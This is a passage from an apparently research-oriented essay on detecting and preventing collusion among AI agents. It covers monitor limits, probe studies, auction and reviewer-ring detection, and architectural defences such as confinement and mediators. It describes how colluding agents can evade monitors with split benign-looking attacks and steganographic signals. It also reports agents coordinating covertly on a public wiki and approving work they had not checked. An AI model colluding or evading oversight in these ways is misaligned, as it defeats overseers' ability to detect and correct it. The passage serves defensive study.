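Even establishing dependence is difficult, because the monitor must know how often independent agents would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that this rate depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If the questions are equally hard and the models' errors are independent, both models would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68%. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest right, they would agree on 76%. Their errors on the harder questions are still independent,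 and the extra agreement comes from the differences in difficulty.

In the haulage auctions, a simple count of matching bids can be badly misleading. Suppose two honest firms use the same model, which on a typical contract bids €10,000 with a probability of 60%, €9,900 with 20% and €9,800 with 20%. Even if each agent draws its bid independently, the two bids match in 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of auctions.

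Two other firms use different models, and their agents' bids would match in only 10% of auctions if both agents bid honestly. These agents collude in one auction out of five, always bidding the same price when they do, and bid honestly in the rest. Their bids match in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of auctions.

| Pair of bidders | Matching bids |
|---|---|
| Honest, same model | 44% |
| Colluding in one auction out of five, different models | 28% |
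| Honest, different models | 10% |

If a monitor flags every pair with more than 40% matching bids, it flags the honest firms and misses the colluders. If half of all honest pairs share a model, honest pairs match 27% of the time on average. The total variation distance between honest and colluding pairs is then 0.01 for a monitor that is given only whether the two bids in a single auction match.

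The monitor can do much better if it knows which models the firms use, because it can then compare the colluders' 28% with an expected 10%. About 50 auctions would be enough to tell these rates apart. That would show that the firms' bids are dependent, but not that the firms are colluding, because both might receive the same bulletin on fuel prices and raise their bids to the same round number when fuel becomes expensive.

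### Honest dependence in a real auction

In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in a real market. On Ethereum, a public blockchain, firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks and bid to have their block added next. The highest bidder wins and pays the seller the amount it bid. The data cover 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days.

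Xu and colleagues start from a kind of coordination that leaves each bidder's own record unchanged. If two bidders independently choose random bids between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they choose a shared bid in the same random way, it averages 1/2, and the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. As with the payment agents that always acted in the same half of the day, a monitor that watches only one bidder can do no better than guess, while one that compares the two can see the pattern.

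Agents can produce such a pattern without trying to. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, each under three prompts, and removed the part of each bid that the order's visible features could explain. What remained had an average correlation of 0.053 between agents on the same model and almost exactly zero between agents on different models. The small same-model correlation disappeared when the models sampled their answers more randomly. Different models do correlate strongly in forecasting, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because good forecasters are all drawn towards the same true answer, while a bid has no such answer.

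Comparing bidders in pairs would work well if honest builders bid independently. A monitor with 20,000 shared rounds could then treat any correlation above about 0.03 as suspicious, and more rounds would allow an even lower threshold. In practice, the builders' bids were strongly correlated, mainly because some operators bid under several names, which is lawful and common. To keep false alarms to 5% of honest pairs, a monitor would have needed a threshold of about 0.91 in the raw data. Removing pairs that two sets of labels linked to the same operator lowered the threshold to 0.81, and removing pairs that submitted bids at the same time lowered it to 0.50, which was still about 20 times as high as it would have been if builders had bid independently.

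More data does not solve this. Xu and colleagues increased the number of rounds from 100 to 3,000 for 55 pairs of builders with long shared histories. The correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the correlation that 95% of pairs stayed below hardly changed, from 0.91 to 0.89. A longer record only makes the measurement of a real correlation more precise. In a simulation based on the market data, five colluders who stayed at the 0.50 threshold could take 4.6% of the seller's revenue.

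These thresholds depend on treating the remaining pairs as honest, and nobody knows whether they are. If some of them collude, the true threshold is lower. The timing filter can push the estimate the other way, because bidders that submit at the same moment may be real competitors, and removing them makes the threshold look too low. The builders also don't run language models, so the study combines a mechanism shown in simulated agents with a threshold measured in another kind of market.

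Five pairs of identities in the data looked exactly like conspirators, though each pair belonged to a single operator. The bids within a pair had correlations of up to 0.992, and the two identities almost never outbid each other, so a monitor designed to catch conspiracies would flag these pairs first.

For this reason, Xu and colleagues propose counting a market's independent decision-makers. They use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the bidders' squared shares, where a bidder's share is how often it leads the bidding. On one day with 40 identities, the index was 0.066, about the same as in a market with 15 equal bidders. After they grouped the identities under 23 operators, it was 0.228, equivalent to between four and five equal bidders. At that level, competition among bidders is weak, whether or not anyone has conspired.

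This count is useful because it doesn't require the monitor to judge anyone's intentions. But it doesn't show whether separate operators are colluding, since two that coordinate still count as two unless the monitor groups them by their behaviour. Grouping by behaviour alone was unreliable. At one setting it split up a single operator's five identities and merged two operators that were labelled as separate. A concentrated market doesn't prove misconduct either. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) modelled the same auctions and concluded that a few builders come to dominate without colluding because builders compete with unequal resources.

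### Reviewers who bid for each other's papers

People who collude can hide among honest groups in the same way. Reviewers at computer science conferences bid on papers, which means saying in advance which ones they would like to review. Many reviewers have also submitted papers. Members of a collusion ring bid on each other's papers so that they can review them and recommend acceptance. Honest specialists in a small field also tend to bid on each other's papers, because they want to read each other's work.

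Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether software could find such rings. They used real bids from a 2021 conference with 596 reviewers, and a partly synthetic dataset with 2,483. They assumed all these bids were honest, then turned randomly chosen reviewers into a ring by adding bids on one another's papers. They varied the size of the ring and how many of the possible bids within it were made. The detection algorithms received only the bids and the lists of authors, and searched for groups with unusually dense bidding. One algorithm had previously caught fake Twitter followers, and another was designed to find fake product reviews.

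The algorithms found large, dense rings but missed many smaller ones. When ten colluders all bid on each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects had an average overlap of 31% with the ring, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. Rings that escaped every algorithm could still get one of their members assigned to 30% of the ring's papers in the conference data and 24% in the other dataset. In these rings, up to 54% of colluders in the conference data and up to 35% in the other dataset had at least one paper assigned to another member. Jecmen and colleagues did not measure how many more papers the rings would have got accepted.

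A better algorithm might find some of the missed rings in the same data. No honest group of eight to twelve reviewers in the conference data had all bid on each other's work, yet every algorithm missed rings that did. Rings that bid no more densely than existing honest groups are harder to detect, because a monitor that judges by size and density can't flag them without also flagging the honest groups. Jecmen and colleagues warn that a false accusation can ruin a reviewer's career and call for a manual investigation before anyone acts on an alarm. They also suggest giving detectors more data, such as past co-authorships and how closely each paper matches a reviewer's own research. Conferences can instead assign reviewers partly at random, which limits what a ring can gain without identifying it.

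### Agreement and parallel conduct

Competition law has faced the same problem with human sellers. According to Calvano and colleagues, antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements between competitors. If sellers charge the same high price without an agreement, this parallel conduct is usually lawful by itself.

This distinction has a practical reason. Two petrol stations on the same road can see each other's prices, and a station that matches its neighbour's price is doing what any competent seller would do. A law against matching would require the owner to ignore the neighbour's price, and it would be hard to know how to comply. An agreement is a separate act that a seller can avoid, and it may leave evidence such as a meeting or an email.

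Pricing agents make it harder to rely on that distinction. The sellers in these experiments kept prices high without agreeing to anything, and no person intended them to. Xu and colleagues note that a legal doctrine may depend on a "meeting of the minds", and that there is none to find in such a case. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but they consider prices well above the competitive level a concern for competition authorities.

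If prices are too high, the company that runs the haulage auction can replace the bidders or change the rules without proving an agreement or knowing the cause. A monitor whose job is to identify colluders does need to know the cause. Agents that send hidden messages use a key or a method that an investigator might find, but when two agents collude tacitly, each keeping prices high because it expects the other to do so, there may be nothing more to find.

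### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Defenders of detection can reply that matching behaviour is ambiguous only when the monitor has no other evidence. Data on costs can rule out some innocent explanations. If the haulage firms' bids rise and fall with the price of fuel, fuel costs may explain the match. If fuel becomes cheaper and both bids stay at €10,000, fuel costs don't explain it, but a shared habit of choosing round numbers still could.

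Natural experiments can provide stronger evidence. Lee describes a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that began to use pricing software. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software only helped a station set better prices, a single adopter should have benefited too. The pattern fits software that keeps prices high only when the competing station also uses software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations. The software did not use language models, and the stations had no known way to communicate through it.

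A monitor with enough control can also produce evidence of collusion by intervening. Calvano and colleagues did this by forcing one agent to cut its price. Its rival's response pointed to collusion, because a rival that was charging too much by mistake would have had no reason to respond. The opening prices in Lee's market help to identify prices that match without collusion. Agents whose prices match before they have seen each other's prices can't be reacting to each other, so their shared model and instructions are enough to explain the match.

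Such evidence rules out some innocent explanations, but it may not rule out all of them. In the block-building auctions, five colluders could take 10.6% of revenue while staying under the threshold, and information on timing reduced that to 4.6%. Colluders may also change their behaviour once they know what a monitor looks for, a problem that economists have studied in tests for cartels. The petrol study compared many local markets, so it shows the software's average effect but not which stations were coordinating. The company with two haulage agents and a single history of bids cannot make such a comparison unless it runs the experiment itself.

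## The case for detection: letting the monitor see more

Whether collusion can be distinguished from benign traffic depends on what the monitor observes. Two agents' messages may look ordinary, but the activations behind them may not, or a comparison with last month's messages may reveal a pattern. Defenders of detection therefore argue that a failing monitor needs a better view. For monitors that check one message at a time, Hu and Wang argue that the solution is to change what the monitor observes, because a stronger classifier looking at the same message won't help.

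In principle, a larger view can't make detection harder, because the monitor can ignore the extra information. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore at least as large in the larger view as in the smaller one. But it may be no larger, and even if it is, the monitor still has to find the difference. Both problems arise when researchers join the steps of a task, compare many agents or read the models' activations.

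### Joining up the steps

In Hu and Wang's main experiments, three agents each write part of a report, and another agent assembles the parts into a program that steals login credentials. Hu and Wang vary only how much evidence of the attack is left in each part. They measure detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that checked the parts one by one scored between 0.86 and 1.00 when the parts contained suspicious-looking material, but about 0.60 when they read like ordinary text.

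They repeated the test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agent security that comes with its own trained detector. Splitting the attack was not enough to defeat this detector, which still scored 0.82 to 0.84. Once each part also looked benign, the detector gave attack parts an average suspicion score of 0.046 and benign ones 0.049. The results then depended on what the monitor examined:

| What the monitor examined | AUROC |
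|---|---|
| Each part alone | about 0.50 |
| All parts joined end to end | about 0.50 |
| Whether the parts fit together into one object | 1.000 |

The last row shows that the missing evidence was in the relationship between the parts. It doesn't show that a company could have a perfect monitor, because the scoring rule looks for exactly the structure these attacks have.

A fairer test uses a monitor that has never seen an attack. Hu and Wang trained one only on benign traffic and let it examine the assembled text. Its AUROC averaged 0.874, but it caught only 6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, 25% at a rate of 5%, and 36% at a rate of 10%. If one episode in 1,000 is collusive, as in the payment company's case, the 1% setting would produce 6 real alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 episodes.

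This monitor mainly measured how much the assembled text looked like computer code. When the benign traffic also contained real code, its AUROC fell to 0.090, meaning it almost always rated the honest code as more suspicious than the attack. Its AUROC was 0.406 when the harmful content was an instruction in plain English.

Seeing everything isn't enough either if the harm is in a form that the monitor can't read. Hu and Wang gave several monitors the parts of 50 attacks, with each monitor's threshold set to allow 5% false alarms:

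| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Sees all parts, without the decoding method | 0 |
| Language model asked to reconstruct the hidden content | 6 |
| Trained detector reading the full record | 10 |
| Sees all parts and has the decoding method | 50 |

The language model flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but it also flagged 34% of the benign cases, and its reconstructions were usually wrong. Hu and Wang present the last row as an upper limit on what a monitor could do, since a real defender would not usually have the decoding method.

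The parts of a harmful program must be assembled before it can run, so a monitor in the right place has a chance to read it. The payment agents can approve inflated invoices without assembling anything. If their whole transcript has the same distribution as benign traffic, a monitor that joins its parts still cannot tell the two apart, because the total variation distance (TV) is also zero for the joined view. Any remaining evidence lies outside the transcript, for example in the amounts the company pays.

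### Comparing agents across a population

The company that runs the haulage auction, by contrast, can see the bidding agents' messages, bids and timing but can't inspect their models, because the agents belong to other firms. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a monitor for this situation. Steganalysis means detecting hidden messages from their statistical traces, without necessarily decoding them.

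Ghanem's monitor compares the agents' wording with ordinary text and looks for unusual patterns in their timing and use of tools. It also shuffles the agents' names in the records to see whether a pattern depends on who did what. The main signal is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose two haulage firms each win half the auctions, and one firm's agent uses one of two phrases, each equally often. If the phrase is unrelated to the result, the mutual information is zero. If an observer who knows the phrase can guess the winner 75% of the time, it is about 0.19 bits. A monitor already set to watch for these phrases would need about 40 auctions to detect this link reliably, which would take more than three years if auctions were monthly.

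The monitor turns all this into a single suspicion score, and its operator sets the alarm threshold using honest episodes. Ghanem plans to test it against an attacker that knows the monitor's design. The attacker revises its method after each round, for up to eight rounds, to get a lower score while still passing a minimum amount of information. The planned tests cover auctions, grant reviews and code reviews with 4, 8 or 16 agents, and the monitor sees all, half or a quarter of the record.

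This is a much better test than a fixed set of attacks, but Ghanem labels every number in the results tables an illustrative placeholder, to be replaced by measurements. The study therefore provides no evidence yet about the monitor's error rates or how quickly it would become less effective against an adapting attacker.

It does prove a ceiling on any monitor with the same view:

TPR ≤ FPR + √(ε/2)

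ε is the relative entropy between benign and collusive behaviour, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The formula combines the TV bound with a standard inequality that relates TV to relative entropy. If ε is 0.005, the monitor's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 5 percentage points. If the colluders' messages are independent and the monitor sees only a quarter of them, the limit is 2.5 points.

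Ghanem argues that colluders who pass more information generally disturb the traffic more, so a monitor may catch heavy communication and miss light communication. But collusion may need very little communication. In Ghanem's planned environments, one to three bits per round are typically enough, for instance to name the next winner. The earlier coin scheme passes one bit per message without disturbing the traffic. The mutual information between wording and result would also be zero for a monitor without the coin, however many auctions it watched.

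Comparisons across a population can mislead even when the agents hide nothing. For about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board to pass each other answers to research tasks. Murtuza (2026) analysed the public logs in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*. One test counted how many pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents, then shuffled the agents' names to estimate how many such pairs would occur by chance. If agents were answering each other, one might expect more of these pairs than chance would produce.

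Murtuza found significantly fewer. Most often, a single agent made several edits in a row. Yet 31.6% of all revisions contained publicly readable messages to other agents. The agents did often coordinate, but the lower count did not measure this.

An earlier version of the same analysis found "significant" coordination, with a p-value of about 0.0005. That version had accidentally discarded all pairs of edits by the same agent before the test, so it would have produced evidence of collusion from almost any data. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of mixed pairs and the total number of pairs were both 2,286,667.

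### Reading the models' activations

The proofs about hidden messages cover what agents write, so they leave open whether the activations behind the text give the agents away. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained linear probes to find out. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

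s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The z values are the activations, rescaled to be comparable, and the d values are the weights. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, each layer has 5,120 activations per token. Training sets the weights so that colluding agents score higher than honest ones in a set of labelled examples. The probe can then score agents outside that set.

Collusion involves a group, so Rose and colleagues tested five ways to combine the evidence. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a group of four with two colluders. If the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2, Peak Suspicion gives 2.1 and Deception Split gives 2.0. If something unrelated to collusion raised all four scores by 2, Peak Suspicion would rise to 4.1, but Deception Split would stay at 2.0. The Asymmetry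 Probe combines several measures of how the scores are spread. The remaining two methods use the activations more directly. Sorted Concatenation trains a classifier on all four agents' activations together, and Activation Alignment measures how similar those activations are.

The benchmark, NARCBench, trains the probes on simulated committees that vote on questions in 17 fields, from medical ethics to sport. Two of the four members have instructions to push one option and a private channel in which to plan. Rose and colleagues then tested the probes, without retraining, on six unfamiliar kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. They also tested them on a blackjack game in which one player counts cards and secretly tells a partner, through ordinary table talk, when to bet more. The table gives the AUROC of the best method for each model:

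| Model | Committees, in fields left out of training | Unfamiliar tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

These figures somewhat overstate what an operator could expect, because each is the best of five methods and an operator would have to choose one in advance. Activation Alignment scored 0.99 on GPT-OSS's blackjack games, where Deception Split scored 0.40. On Qwen's unfamiliar tasks, Deception Split scored 0.88 and Activation Alignment 0.48. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, Deception Split fell to 0.58 on Qwen's unfamiliar tasks, although it stayed at 1.00 in blackjack.

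The blackjack result is the most striking, because the players had tried to make their signals look like ordinary conversation. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, asked to look for suspicious behaviour in the same games, flagged every one of them. Rose and colleagues also tried giving it more help:

| What Claude Sonnet 5 received | Collusive games caught, out of 20 | Honest games flagged, out of 20 |
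|---|---|---|
| A general request to watch for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| A warning about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Examples of colluding committees | 11 | 0 |
| Examples of card-counting teams | 20 | 0 |

The probes were trained only on committees, so the third row is the fair comparison, and there the probes clearly did better. But the last row shows that the transcripts, which include the bets, differed between honest and collusive games, even though a reader could miss the collusion. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well probes would work against agents whose transcripts matched benign traffic exactly.

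A high AUROC again hides weak performance at strict thresholds. On Llama's unfamiliar tasks, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false positive rate. That estimate is rough because, with only 36 honest runs, a single false alarm would put the false positive rate at almost 3%.

Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over many episodes. A monitor that runs a fresh test after every episode will eventually accuse honest agents by chance. To avoid this, the monitor instead starts each pair of agents with a score of 1 and multiplies it by some factor after every episode. For honest agents, the factor must average no more than 1, given everything that has happened so far. Ville's inequality then guarantees that an honest pair has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a score of 100, however long the monitor watches.

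In the earlier example, "as discussed" appears in 5% of honest episodes and 7% of collusive ones. The monitor multiplies the score by 7/5 when the phrase appears and by 93/95 when it doesn't, so the factor averages exactly 1 when the agents are honest. A colluding pair's score would reach 100 after about 1,250 episodes on average. If the two rates were equal, the factor would always be 1 and the score would never change. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this approach with their probes.

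### Instructions and decisions

In NARCBench, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acts on it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46).

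Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe whose honest examples included refusers. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, so most of its success had come from the prompt. To find a signal of the decision itself, they gave agents identical instructions, let each one choose whether to join, and trained another probe on the choices. This probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal.

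The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts to collude each monitor caught before the committee voted, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| NARCBench method | 6% |
| Best language model reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |

The 86% is the least informative figure for an operator, because an operator can usually read its own agents' prompts and would find such an instruction there. The 45% is closer to what the operator needs. If one episode in 1,000 were collusive, it would mean about one real case for every 23 alarms. In the earlier example, where the TV was 0.02, no monitor with the same false positive rate could do better than one real case for every 334 alarms.

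Some benchmarks also contain simpler giveaways. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that checked only for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. A classifier using only features such as message length and speaking order scored 0.883 at telling colluders from ordinary honest agents. Similarly, Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only the length of each record scored 0.940 on R-Judge, a benchmark for agent safety.

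Agents may also collude without being instructed to, and the evidence on detecting this is mixed. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, and their probes picked out these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, though the probes may have recognised traces of the training as well as the goal. Rose and colleagues tested collusion that nobody had asked for. Two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software limit kept them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The five detection methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them did no better than guessing.

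It isn't clear that all 229 cases were collusion. The agents reasoned openly about colluding in only two of them, and Rose and colleagues say that the agents may simply have shown poor judgement. If so, some of the probes' negative results were correct. The label is uncertain because nobody told the agents to collude, and any test of emergent collusion will have this problem.

### Access and deliberate obfuscation

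A monitor can use activations only if it has access to them. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public). If the payment company runs both agents on an open-weight model, it can train and use probes itself, but if it rents a closed model, it depends on the provider to do so. Access is even harder to get in the haulage auction, because each bidder controls its own agent and has no reason to let a customer inspect it. Ghanem suggests that cooperating firms could offer each other limited, audited access to activations, though colluding firms would presumably refuse.

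Agents might also learn to disguise their activations. Rose and colleagues told Qwen agents that they were being evaluated, and the agents colluded anyway. Deception Split's average AUROC over the unfamiliar tasks and blackjack fell from 0.89 to 0.82. This result is mildly reassuring, but nobody had trained those agents to avoid detection. Mohsin and Rahman describe a test by Das and colleagues in which probes with a fixed threshold caught fewer colluders after a warning that a probe was monitoring them, although the AUROC barely changed. Mohsin and Rahman also cite evidence that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade probes.

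Probes can therefore reveal collusion that a text monitor misses, but they are not guaranteed to. Rose and colleagues accept this and recommend designing systems so that any collusion remains detectable.

### Careless and partly competent colluders

Colluders have to be very good at hiding to reach the theoretical limits, and many won't be. In Hu and Wang's experiments, between 58% and 100% of attacks succeeded when there was no monitor. A monitor that checked the parts of an attack one at a time stopped every attack whose parts still contained suspicious-looking material, in 50 attempts on each of four models. That monitor can't stop the best attacks, but removing it would let the crude ones through as well.

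The blackjack players were only partly competent. In nine of the 20 collusive games, the partner's bets followed the card count weakly or not at all, yet the probes still separated these games from honest ones almost perfectly. A text monitor given the kind of cheating to look for also caught them all. Companies that find one case of collusion can use it to look for similar ones, even if they missed the first when it happened.

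However, open behaviour is not always incriminating. In 43% of the attempts to collude in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, at least one colluder argued publicly for the group's chosen option before the vote. But some honest members also argued for it, so the best monitor Mohsin and Rahman could build from the members' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. In code reviews, the same approach caught 36%. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents could often identify willing partners in public discussion without alerting monitors that read the whole conversation.

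The agents on the German wiki carelessly left thousands of readable messages on a public website. Even so, Murtuza's first search, which used general words such as "message" and "reply", found only 33 of them among 13,692 revisions. After reading a sample and learning the agents' own vocabulary, Murtuza found 4,320. The wiki's volunteer moderator had noticed the problem without statistics and spent weeks deleting pages by hand. In the week after a deletion, a page received on average 0.6 fewer edits than in the week before. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because the moderator was likely to delete pages that had just been busy. At least 53 agents recreated something the moderator had deleted.

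## The case for architecture: closing and narrowing the channels between agents

Detection fails when colluding agents write what honest agents would have written. A defence that limits what any message can carry doesn't need to tell the two apart. For example, the payment company could replace the requester's line of explanation with a fixed form. This would remove a place where colluding agents could hide signals, though it would also limit what honest agents could express.

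The proofs about hidden messages also help the defender, because they all require some randomness in honest output, and the system's designer decides how much to allow.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists met this problem when users began to share computers and run each other's programs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. Unlike a program that gives wrong results, a program that leaks generally leaves no evidence, so Lampson looked for ways to block leaks.

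A program can leak a customer's data through its memory, its files, a message or the bill. The program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program can hide data in the amount. If it may charge anything from €100.00 to €109.99, it has 1,000 amounts to choose from, enough to reveal any three-digit number in the customer's records. The customer might find every one of those amounts reasonable.

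The solution is for the customer to compute the bill, so that the program can no longer use the amount to send information. For example, if the owner publishes a price of €2 per 1,000 records, a customer with 52,000 records calculates a bill of €104.00. Lampson calls this masking and compares it to a purchase order, which the seller can accept or decline. The seller should decide before its program sees the data, because a later refusal could carry information. The payment company could mask the amounts in its agents' requests by having its own software copy them from the invoices.

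Masking works only if the customer can calculate the bill. Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who can only check that the bill looks roughly right. The only remaining guarantee is that the leak cannot exceed the information one bill can carry, multiplied by the number of bills. With 1,000 plausible amounts, each bill can carry about 10 bits, so monthly bills can leak up to about 120 bits a year.

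Designers have many other channels to close. Lampson describes two programs that communicate through a file without writing anything in it. One opens or closes the file, and the other checks whether the file is in use. A program can also slow the computer down in a pattern that another program measures. The designer has to find every such channel, and Lampson doubts that anyone could do this rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity.

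Complete isolation would solve the problem but is impractical. Lampson instead requires that a confined program keep no information between calls and that any program it calls be either trusted or confined too. For the payment agents, this would mean erasing their memory after each request and applying the same limits to every tool and agent they use.

### Noninterference and capacity

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a general definition of a closed channel, which they called noninterference. According to SRI, the institute whose researchers developed the theory, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later sees. For a system without randomness, this can be written as

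view_B(h) = view_B(h without A's actions)

Here h is any sequence of actions, A is the sender and B is the receiver. Under the definition, B sees the same thing whether or not A acted. The definition covers file locks and slow computers as well as messages, because it concerns effects rather than particular kinds of channel. The UT Austin lecture *Non-Interference* explains that if one party must never communicate with another, nothing the first does should have effects that the second can see.

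The same indistinguishability that hides collusion here works against the colluders. The receiving agent's view is the same with or without a hidden message, so the agent can't read the message.

The payment agents could not do their work under complete noninterference, because the approver has to see the request. The company can still demand it for things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a request or the minute in which it arrives. For the rest, the company can limit the channel's capacity, which is the most information the channel can carry each time an agent uses it. If the sender chooses freely among N options and the receiver always sees the choice correctly, the capacity in bits is

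C = log₂ N

An approver with a free choice among 16 equally acceptable replies can therefore send at most 4 bits per reply (2⁴ = 16), or 200 bits over 50 replies. A fixed reply carries no information. These limits hold for any code or secret key the agents might use, and the company doesn't need to know what honest replies usually look like to rely on them.

The calculation has to include everything the receiver can observe. An approver that can only approve or reject sends at most 1 bit. If it can also choose the minute of the hour in which to reply, it has 120 options and can send almost 7 bits. The company can remove the extra capacity by releasing all replies on the hour.

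Random changes reduce capacity too. If a gateway between the agents has a 50% chance of replacing each reply with a random one from the same list of 16, the capacity falls from 4 bits to about 1.2. If it replaces every reply this way, the capacity is zero. Honest agents lose nothing in either case, as long as the 16 replies are interchangeable.

### Protocols with only one valid message

Cryptographers have used both methods, removing choices and adding randomness, to build protocols that colluders can't exploit. They began with games such as poker. Players who don't trust each other can play over a network without a dealer by following a cryptographic protocol. But the protocol requires random choices to keep each player's cards private, and two cheating players can use those choices to tell each other their cards.

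Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, argue that such hidden messages can be prevented even though they can't be detected. In the first of their solution's two stages, before the deal, the players make all the random choices that the protocol will need. Cheats can hide messages at this stage, but they have no cards to tell each other about yet, and they could have talked before the game anyway.

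During the game, every message goes to all the players, and earlier choices determine what it must be. Other players can't predict the message, but they can check a proof that it is the only valid one for the sender's move. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

The proofs are safe only if each player's accomplices don't know that player's secret key. The players therefore end the first stage by giving each other random strings in sealed envelopes. As long as one player is honest, each cheater's key depends on a string that the other cheaters haven't seen.

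The guarantee is relative to an ideal game in which each player sits alone in a sealed room and can communicate only with a trusted dealer. Cheats can do no more through the protocol than they could in that game. They can still agree on a strategy beforehand and signal through their bets, because both are possible in the ideal game too. The protocol also doesn't stop them from winking or timing their messages.

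Lepinski and colleagues proved that this result needs a private physical channel such as the envelopes, a game of limited length, and moves that everyone can see. In ordinary poker, for example, all the players see which cards someone replaces. If they saw only how many, a collusion-free protocol would be impossible.

Envelopes are hard to replace in a digital system. Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, criticise earlier solutions for relying on physical presence, envelopes or extreme isolation. A later design, *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, also begins with a setup stage. In its security test, the sender receives a random secret bit after the setup. The design is secure if the chance that the receiver guesses the bit and an observer accepts the exchange is at most barely above one half. This guarantee holds only if at least one of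 the two parties was honest during the setup. Two payment agents that colluded from the start wouldn't meet this condition, so the company would have to take part in the setup itself.

### Mediators and reverse firewalls

Alwen, shelat and Visconti (2008), in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, add randomness instead of removing it. All messages pass through a mediator, which replaces the sender's random choices with its own. In one common form of encryption, an encrypted message m consists of two numbers:

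(gʳ, m·hʳ)

The numbers g and h are public, and the sender picks r at random. A dishonest sender can pick an r that makes the result carry a signal. The mediator picks its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ, which gives

(gʳ⁺ˢ, m·hʳ⁺ˢ)

The receiver can still decrypt this to m, but r + s is random whatever r was, so the signal is gone. The mediator doesn't need to read m or detect a signal. In the earlier coin scheme, a gateway could likewise remove the signal by tossing its own coin to choose the wording.

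A dishonest mediator could pass secret messages between colluders, so the protocols of Alwen and colleagues would no longer prevent collusion. They would still protect the honest players' privacy and the correctness of the result. A player can also send a signal by quitting. A player that can quit in any of 15 rounds, or not at all, has 16 options and can send up to 4 bits. Alwen and colleagues' definition of security allows this leak. Their protocols also don't change the rules of the game. Bidders in US radio spectrum auctions found ways to divide up the licences by signalling through their bids, and a mediator that delivers every bid correctly would deliver those signals too.

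A reverse firewall protects a protocol participant whose own computer may be compromised. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) describes it as a machine that sits between that computer and the outside world and can alter messages in both directions. The firewall must not break the protocol when the computer works properly, must preserve the protocol's security however the computer behaves, and must stop the computer from leaking information.

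Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin over a network, and Bob has tampered with Alice's computer. Both computers try to bias the result in Bob's favour, and the firewall has to keep the toss fair without knowing any of Alice's secrets. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz showed how two parties can carry out any joint calculation with this kind of protection. They also showed how to modify any protocol so that a firewall stops leaks to someone who only listens. Users can put several firewalls in a row, and only one of them has to work correctly.

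The setup stage used in collusion-free poker would be unsafe here because a compromised computer may hold secrets from the beginning and can leak them during the setup, whereas poker cheats have nothing to reveal before the deal. AI agents that have already read confidential files could leak their contents in the same way.

### Why free-form language does not fit

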